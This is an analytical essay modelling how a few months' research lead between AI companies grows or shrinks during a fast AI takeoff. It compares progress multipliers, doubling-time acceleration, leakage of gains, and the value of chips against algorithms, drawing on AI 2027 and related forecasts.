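The superhuman AI researcher's multiplier affects the length of takeoff most because it sets the speed at the end of the first step and the start of the second, which are the two longest. Halving it adds 0.13 years to the first step and 0.18 to the second. The superintelligent AI researcher's multiplier also affects two steps, but they are shorter, and the superhuman coder's multiplier affects only the first step.

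The multiplier for superintelligence hardly affects the leader's advantage, because the company reaches it only at the end and spends most of the last step at multipliers much closer to 250.

An error in the 25 would change the length of takeoff more than the table shows, because Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied it to get the 250 and the 2,000. Halving all three multipliers lengthens takeoff by 68%, to 1.44 years. The survey chain that produced one of the two estimates behind the 25 has a 90% interval of 8 to 139. If the later multipliers changed in proportion, takeoff would last two years with a multiplier of 8 and four months with one of 139.

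Halving the superhuman coder's multiplier lengthens the takeoff but doesn't change the leader's final lead, which depends only on what the leader did in its last three months. Halving the superintelligent AI researcher's multiplier has the largest effect of the four. The rival then reaches that milestone two or three days before the leader reaches superintelligence. Without the halving, the rival is still a month short of the milestone when the leader reaches superintelligence.

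Halving all four multipliers narrows the lead but leaves it very large. The last step then takes nearly four months. By the time the leader finishes it, the rival has passed the superintelligent AI researcher milestone and done about a tenth of the remaining research. It is still 85 years of human-only research behind, and the leader's research is more than six times faster than the rival's.

### Longer human-only times

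The length of each step is proportional to its human-only time. Doubling the human-only time of the first step alone would lengthen takeoff by 47%, of the second by 35% and of the third by 19%. Halving a multiplier has about as large an effect, but the human-only times could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

The takeoff forecast's 80% intervals run from two months to a year for the first step and from two weeks to six years for the second. For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a range of 0.01 to more than 100 years. No plausible change to the multiplier of 2,000 could have a comparable effect.

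How far ahead a three-month lead puts the leader also depends on the length of the last step. If that step required 950 years of human research instead of 95, it would take 1.6 years. When the leader finished, the rival would be 338 human-only years behind, about three times as many as before. But its AI would be much closer to the leader's, with a multiplier of about 955, almost half the leader's instead of a thirtieth. Human-only years are therefore a poor measure of a lead when the human-only times are uncertain.

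### Whether doublings speed up

Measuring the gap between the two companies in doublings of the multiplier avoids this problem. The gap then depends on the rival's lag compared with the time the multiplier takes to double, and on *b*, the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before.

Suppose the leader's first doubling takes *F* months. It completes *n* doublings after

*F* × (1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^(*n* − 1)) = *F* × (1 − *b*^*n*) / (1 − *b*).

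A rival *w* months behind is where the leader was *w* months ago. Say the leader had completed *k* doublings by then, where *k* need not be a whole number. The times differ by *w*, so

*F* × (1 − *b*^*k*) / (1 − *b*) = *F* × (1 − *b*^*n*) / (1 − *b*) − *w*.

Solving for *b*^*k* gives

*b*^*k* = *b*^*n* + (*w*/*F*) × (1 − *b*).

Taking logarithms then gives the gap, *n* − *k*:

*G* = ln(1 + (*w*/*F*) × (1 − *b*) / *b*^*n*) / ln(1/*b*).

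With a first doubling of four months, a lag of two months and a *b* of 0.7, (*w*/*F*) × (1 − *b*) is 0.15. After four doublings, *b*^*n* is 0.24, so the gap is ln(1.625) / 0.357, or 1.36 doublings. The next table repeats the calculation for other values. If every doubling takes the same time, the formula is undefined, but the gap is *w*/*F*.

| *b* | Gap after 1 doubling | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
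| 0.7 | 0.54 | 1.36 | 3.6 |
| 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

At a *b* of 0.7, the leader's sixth doubling takes three weeks, the seventh two weeks and the eighth ten days. A lag of two months covers all three and more than half of the fifth. At a *b* of 1.2, the eighth doubling takes over 14 months, so two months covers only a small part of it.

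The lag is two months in both the first case and the last. After eight doublings, the leader's multiplier is 12 times the rival's in the first case and 9% higher in the last. These doublings take about a year in the first case and five and a half years in the last.

Both values of *b* are realistic. In the April forecast, the multiplier's first doubling, from 5 to 10, takes three months, and its last, from 1,000 to 2,000, takes eight days, which gives an average *b* of about 0.73. For the rebuilt model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a median of 1.2 for improvements in research taste alone. Davidson and Houlden's median *r* of 1.2 corresponds to a *b* of 0.89, though *b* soon rises above 1 in their model as *r* falls.

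Halving every multiplier makes each doubling take twice as long but leaves *b* unchanged. In the first row of the table, that would reduce the final gap from 3.6 doublings to 2.3, while raising *b* from 0.7 to 1.2 reduces it to 0.13. The leader's advantage therefore depends much more on whether progress accelerates than on how fast research goes at any one milestone.

However, *b* can't stay below 1 indefinitely, because with a *b* of 0.7 the leader's multiplier would become infinite after just over 13 months. The leader would instead run into limits, its doublings would take longer, and the rival would start to close the gap. The advantage peaks shortly before that happens, and the leader may have only about as long as the original lag to use it.

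### How leaks change the gap

So far the rival has had to discover everything itself. Now suppose that, in addition to its own discoveries, it immediately gets a share *z* of the leader's gains through published work, departing staff or spying.

If the rival is *G* doublings behind, its own research proceeds at *b*^*G* times the leader's pace. At a *b* of 0.7, for example, a rival one doubling behind moves 70% as fast. Adding the leaks, the gap grows at a rate of

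1 − *b*^*G* − *z*

doublings for each doubling the leader completes. A rival one doubling behind therefore needs 30% of the leader's gains just to keep the gap from growing.

The next table uses the same four-month doubling and two-month lag, with a *b* of 0.7. The gap at the start is 0.39 doublings.

| Share of gains that leak | Gap after 1 doubling | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.36 | 3.6 |
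| 5% | 0.49 | 1.00 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the rival catches up if leakage exceeds 13%. Smaller leaks only slow the growth of the lead. When *b* is 1.2, the gap closes even without leaks, and with 10% leakage, the rival catches up during the leader's fourth doubling.

The further behind the rival is, the more of the leader's gains must leak to keep the gap from growing. At a *b* of 0.7 and a gap of three doublings, about two thirds of them would have to leak. A single theft, like that of Agent-2 in the AI 2027 story, has a less lasting effect than a continuing leak. If a theft halved the gap after the leader's fourth doubling and nothing else leaked, the gap would still grow to 2.1 doublings by the leader's eighth, compared with 3.6 without the theft.

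The calculation assumes that the rival can immediately use what it learns. A company with too few chips or different methods might take months to apply it, and when doubling times are short, that delay would cancel much of the benefit.

### Arguments for and against a widening lead

If progress sustains its own acceleration, in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, the company with better technology also improves it faster, so its lead widens. They cite studies of past software progress which found that this doesn't happen without additional feedback, such as AI doing the research. If so, a lead in algorithms would tend to shrink while humans did most of the research.

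Lifland argued in an AXRP interview that being two months ahead in a fast takeoff is "a very wide range". He expects some winner-take-all effects to grow stronger as AI becomes more capable, even if the race is close at first. For example, the leader might buy its rivals' chips because its better AI could make better use of them. A government might also back one company and help it crush the others, even if their AIs were nearly as good.

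The first of these arguments depends on *b*, since two months is a wide gap only if doublings have become short. It also depends on the length of takeoff, since two months is a much smaller share of Lifland's current two-year median than of the April forecast's ten months. The argument about government support assumes a government willing to favor one developer, but it doesn't require a low *b* or a long lag.

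Lifland also told AXRP that a closer race would probably shorten the time between building an AI and releasing it. Rivals would then have more to copy, so a company with a small lead might reveal more of its progress than one with a large lead. That would make it harder for any company to get far enough ahead for its lead to start growing.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two competing economic blocs. In some simulations, the early lead shrinks because technology spreads and investment adjusts slowly. In others, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance. The leakage calculation has the same kind of threshold, though Sytsma measures gaps in national income rather than research speed.

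In Sytsma's model, an intelligence explosion can widen the lead, but the leader can also pull ahead without one. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it, and the income pays for more hardware. These effects can outweigh the spread of knowledge, because a follower that learns the leader's algorithms still lacks its infrastructure. Leaks might therefore close the research gap but leave the economic gap open.

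Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by acting early, and that leads from an intelligence explosion are generally hard to reverse once established. A simple reason, from the leakage calculation, is that a larger gap takes more leakage to hold steady. But the model assumes that the blocs can deploy their AI reliably, so it leaves out the case where a leader has to stop because its AI may be unsafe, which is how OpenBrain loses its lead in one of the scenario's endings.

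The time it takes to turn an improvement into a better AI that can do research also limits how fast a lead can grow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) divides the strength of AI's feedback on research by how quickly research gets harder. A small advantage grows if this ratio is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. This threshold plays much the same role as *b* = 1. In the basic model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress without changing the ratio.

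A small lead's growth rate can't exceed the logarithm of that ratio divided by the delay, however fast research goes. Burtsev uses a delay of half a year in his main examples, so with a ratio of 2 the lead could double at most once every six months. On the April forecast's path, a three-month lead grows faster than that, from 1.8 doublings to 4.9 in five and a half months.

If a company had to wait months for each new model, a small head start would have less time to grow. The forecast assumes a much shorter delay. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that after the superhuman coder, the companies in their scenario generally keep improving their existing AIs rather than retraining them from scratch.

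Leaks can also speed up the takeoff while shrinking the lead, because the leader learns from its rivals too. In Burtsev's model, this would happen if two equal laboratories each turned one round's gains into new gains 80% as large through their own research, plus another 30% through what the other laboratory passed back. Without sharing, each laboratory's gains would shrink by 20% each round and fade out. With sharing, their combined gains would grow by 10% each round (0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1), but the gap between them would halve (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5).

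Similarly, in Burtsev's simulations, the gap between laboratories that share little gradually widens, and the first to reach superintelligence takes 6.1 years to get there from human-level AI. A group that shares openly, in which no laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, takes 2.8 years even with 20% less research effort. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanisms, so these times aren't forecasts.

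The events of early 2026 support the view that leads tend to narrow. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Anthropic had an especially strong lead in coding agents, the tools that were speeding up AI research, and Claude Mythos seemed to secure it. Yet within a couple of months, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which many people considered as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and had added many of the missing features to its coding agent, Codex. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes the lead passing from company to company, including from Google to Anthropic in the spring.

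This is good evidence that a lead in research tools doesn't automatically grow at today's multipliers, but weaker evidence about a takeoff. Competitors can easily copy the features of a publicly sold coding agent, whereas a company could keep a superhuman AI researcher to itself. The advantage from better tools is also still small enough for ordinary competition to overcome. If one company had a multiplier of 1.8 and another had 1.5, a year of research would put the first only 0.3 years of human-only research further ahead. The second could make that up in about ten weeks, or with one good idea its rival had missed.

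## Faster algorithms against more chips as the source of a lead

A company that is three months ahead in research may face a rival with ten times as many chips. To compare the two advantages, convert both into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If human researchers alone would multiply efficiency by *g* each year, a lead of *w* years at a progress multiplier of *m* is worth as much as having

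*g*^(*m* × *w*)

times the compute.

A common estimate of *g* is 3. Without help from AI, a three-month lead is then equivalent to having 1.3 times the compute. At a multiplier of 5, it is equivalent to about 4 times the compute (3^1.25), and at 25, nearly 1,000 times (3^6.25). A tenfold advantage in compute is equivalent to about five months of research at a multiplier of 5 and one month at 25.

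Lifland's best guess for *g*, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, is 6.3. Anson Ho of Epoch AI prefers 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but says his answer might change from day to day.

| Human-only progress per year (*g*) | Three-month lead at a multiplier of 5 | Three-month lead at 25 | Tenfold compute at 5 | Tenfold compute at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 times the compute | 76 times | 8 months | 7 weeks |
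| 3 | 4 times | 960 times | 5 months | 1 month |
| 6.3 | 10 times | 100,000 times | 3 months | 18 days |
| 10 | 18 times | 1.8 million times | 2.4 months | 15 days |
| 50 | 130 times | 40 billion times | 6 weeks | 9 days |

The largest of these numbers are hard to take literally, partly because the leader's multiplier was lower for most of those three months. On the takeoff forecast's path, a three-month lead is about 3 human-only years by the time the multiplier reaches 25, not 6.25, and is worth about 30 times the compute if *g* is 3.

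The table also leaves out diminishing returns. Estimates of *g* come from years in which companies were quickly adding researchers and chips, while the multiplier holds both fixed. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which would make efficiency proportional to the total effort so far. One more year at the current rate of effort would then add about 1.1 times all previous effort. So if a company stopped adding researchers and chips, *n* years of human-only research would multiply its efficiency by 1 + 1.1*n*.

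By this formula, a three-month lead is worth 2.4 times the compute at a multiplier of 5, instead of 4 times, and about 8 times at 25, instead of nearly 1,000. Ten times the compute is worth a lead of 20 months at 5 and four months at 25. With Ho's faster progress, each tripling of effort would bring a tenfold gain in efficiency, and the three-month lead would be worth 6 times the compute at 5 and 75 times at 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland would object that efficiency understates progress, but how much compute a lead is worth depends as much on how fast research gets harder as on the multiplier.

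### How chips set a company's own pace

Chips also run a company's AI researchers and their experiments, so a company with less compute improves its algorithms more slowly. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of their usual pace. If two companies have the same AIs, and the leader's research goes 25 times faster than humans alone, a rival with a tenth of the chips goes only 10 times faster. (By the forecast's strict definition, both still have a multiplier of 25, but the race depends on the actual pace.)

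The 40% accounts only for the shortage of compute for experiments. The rival can also run only a tenth as many AI researchers, which would roughly halve its pace if Kokotajlo and Lifland are right about the value of extra workers. Together, the two effects would leave 19% of the pace, so the rival's research would go a little under 5 times faster than humans alone.

A lead in chips therefore produces a lead in algorithms too. With paces of 25 and 10, the leader gains 1.25 years of human-only progress on its rival every month. If *g* is 3 and returns don't diminish, that gain is equivalent to another fourfold advantage in compute. With paces of 5 and 2, the same gain takes five months. If scarce experiment compute caps the speedup, chips matter even more, because near the cap a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would progress at close to a tenth of its pace.

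Companies already use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

A company ahead in algorithms can also run more AI researchers on the same chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year.

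### Whether better algorithms need more chips

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with older and newer components. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. All the changes they tested, combined, made small-scale training only about 8 times more efficient.

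Most of the missing gain seems to appear at larger scales. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient than the LSTM, an older kind of language model, at one level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times by extrapolating to the training runs of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which matter more with more compute.

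This favours the company with more chips. Ho quotes figures from the study in which the transformer's advantage grows from 6.3 times to 26 times as training compute grows 30-fold, which works out at about 2.6 times for each tenfold increase. If the next big improvement scaled in the same way, it would be worth about 2.6 times as much to a company with ten times the chips. A rival with fewer chips that stole the idea would gain less from it. Such a rival would also be less likely to discover the idea itself, since the improvement would look modest in small experiments.

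It also makes *g* harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of larger and larger models with the same modern design. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year, but compared with ordinary transformers, they stay twice as efficient throughout. The apparent growth comes from buying more chips, not from new discoveries. If compute were fixed, these gains would stop, and progress would depend on finding another innovation like the transformer. AI systems could search for one much faster than humans, but we can't infer from past growth rates how many such innovations remain.

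The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and Ho points out that the conclusions extend to runs about 100,000 times larger. He also notes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. This supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument that models keep improving at a fixed cost.

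Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly by combining publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years, again at small scale. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with only 3.7 times for better model designs and methods. Together, these gains multiplied training efficiency by 1.57 a year. At that rate, and without diminishing returns, a three-month lead at a multiplier of 25 would be worth 17 times the compute instead of nearly 1,000.

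Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made huge training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. That would make algorithms and chips complements, because a company needs the algorithms to use the chips. They also report Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many of the data improvements by simple trial and error. If so, AI might speed up this part of research a lot, even if good architectures remain hard to find. The study leaves out training after the initial run, which Patel and Han think produced many of the gains of the last two years.

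*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) instead compared 809 finished models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently, but these advantages mattered mostly for smaller models. Compute explained 77% of the best model's performance in the first period of the data and 88% in the last, so Mertens and colleagues doubt that any company or country can stay ahead without superior access to chips.

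This probably overstates the role of chips. In their data, the best model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold in under two years, although Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it usually grows four- to fivefold a year. One reason is that the comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2, even though OpenAI had already released GPT-4. At the usual rate, compute would have grown about 12-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Algorithms would then account for about 45% of progress, close to the half that AI 2027 assumes. The models also date from a time when AI did little of the research, so we can't infer from them what a multiplier of 25 would do.

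### Letting the supply of chips grow

The April forecast holds compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If OpenBrain's supply grew at that rate, the company would have 2.8 times as many chips at the end of a 0.85-year takeoff as at the start. By the 40% rule, its research would then go about 1.5 times faster, a small gain compared with a multiplier that rises from 5 to 2,000.

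Growth in compute matters much more in a slow takeoff. With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model's median takeoff lasts about five years, long enough for chips to multiply almost 400-fold at the same rate. Who got the new chips would matter far more than how the companies had divided the original ones. In simulations where the acceleration fades, a company that couldn't buy chips would stall.

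Even so, AI Futures Project writes that software supplies most of the progress towards human-level AI in most of its simulations. But algorithms alone are less likely to decide a race in the model, because there is enough time for money and industrial capacity to matter.

### How a company can lose each advantage

Rivals can acquire algorithms without building anything, by reading papers, hiring the leader's staff, stealing its code or making the same discovery. Ho says DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Rivals can also use distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with only 3% as much training compute.

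Falling compute requirements help followers too. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the safety research organisation MIRI, estimates how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing level of ability. At 60-fold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a given model after about seven months, compared with a year at Ho's 10-fold rate. By then the leader would have a better model, so this progress reduces the value of a particular model more than it closes the gap at the frontier.

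An advantage in chips takes longer to copy than one in algorithms because chip factories take time to build. But the advantage can also shift when companies buy or rent chips, merge, or lose access through export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology abroad. Controls work slowly because the target keeps the chips it already has. If two companies started with equal supplies, and one company's supply stopped growing while the other's grew 3.3-fold a year, the gap would take almost two years to reach a factor of ten. Controls imposed at the start of the April forecast's takeoff would come too late to create such a gap.

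A merger takes effect sooner, but may speed up research less than people expect. When the American government gives OpenBrain its competitors' chips in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the company's compute grows 2.5-fold. Under the 40% rule, its research would go 1.4 times as fast, or 1.9 times if it also ran more AI researchers. The merger may matter more for removing competitors than for speeding up research.

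Companies publish little about how much compute they use, so the real gaps are hard to judge, but revenue gives some idea of what they can afford. Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (Wu and Ho, October 2026) reported that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap in chips need not be tenfold, since outside investment pays for much of what AI companies spend and Chinese firms can draw on other businesses. But the revenue gap suggests that a Chinese rival would find it much harder to pay for a long race in compute than DeepCent does in the story, where it has half as many chips as OpenBrain.

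### Which advantage decides the race

Suppose a leader follows the April forecast's path, and a rival has ten times as many chips but its AIs are three months behind the leader's. The lower figures for the rival count only its extra experiments, and the higher ones also count its extra AI researchers.

| Leader's pace | Multiplier of the rival's AIs | Rival's pace with ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|
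| 25 | 7 | 18 to 37 |
| 250 | 29 | 73 to 150 |
| 2,000 | 67 | 170 to 350 |

When the leader reaches a superhuman AI researcher, the rival might be catching up or falling behind. By the next milestone, the head start outweighs even a tenfold advantage in chips. If the later multipliers are right, a lead of a few months matters more than any compute advantage a real company is likely to have, though chips would still influence who got that lead.

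Earlier in takeoff, more chips are a bigger advantage than faster algorithms. OpenBrain's multiplier rises only from 3 to 4 between January and March 2027 in the story, so a rival two months behind with ten times the chips would be doing research at least 7.5 times faster than humans. Critics who expect multipliers to stay in this range, whether because human tasks are slow or experiments are scarce, should expect compute to decide the race, as should anyone who thinks algorithmic gains come mainly from scale.

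Chips could also decide who leads at the end of a fast takeoff, because algorithms can't improve forever. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that GATE, Epoch AI's model of economic automation, limits software to 10,000 times its current efficiency by default, while Davidson's model allows a trillion times. If humans tripled efficiency every year, they would reach the first limit in 8 years and the second in 25. At a multiplier of 25, it would take four months and one year. A rival three months behind would reach the same limit three months later, and from then on the company with more chips would have the stronger AI.
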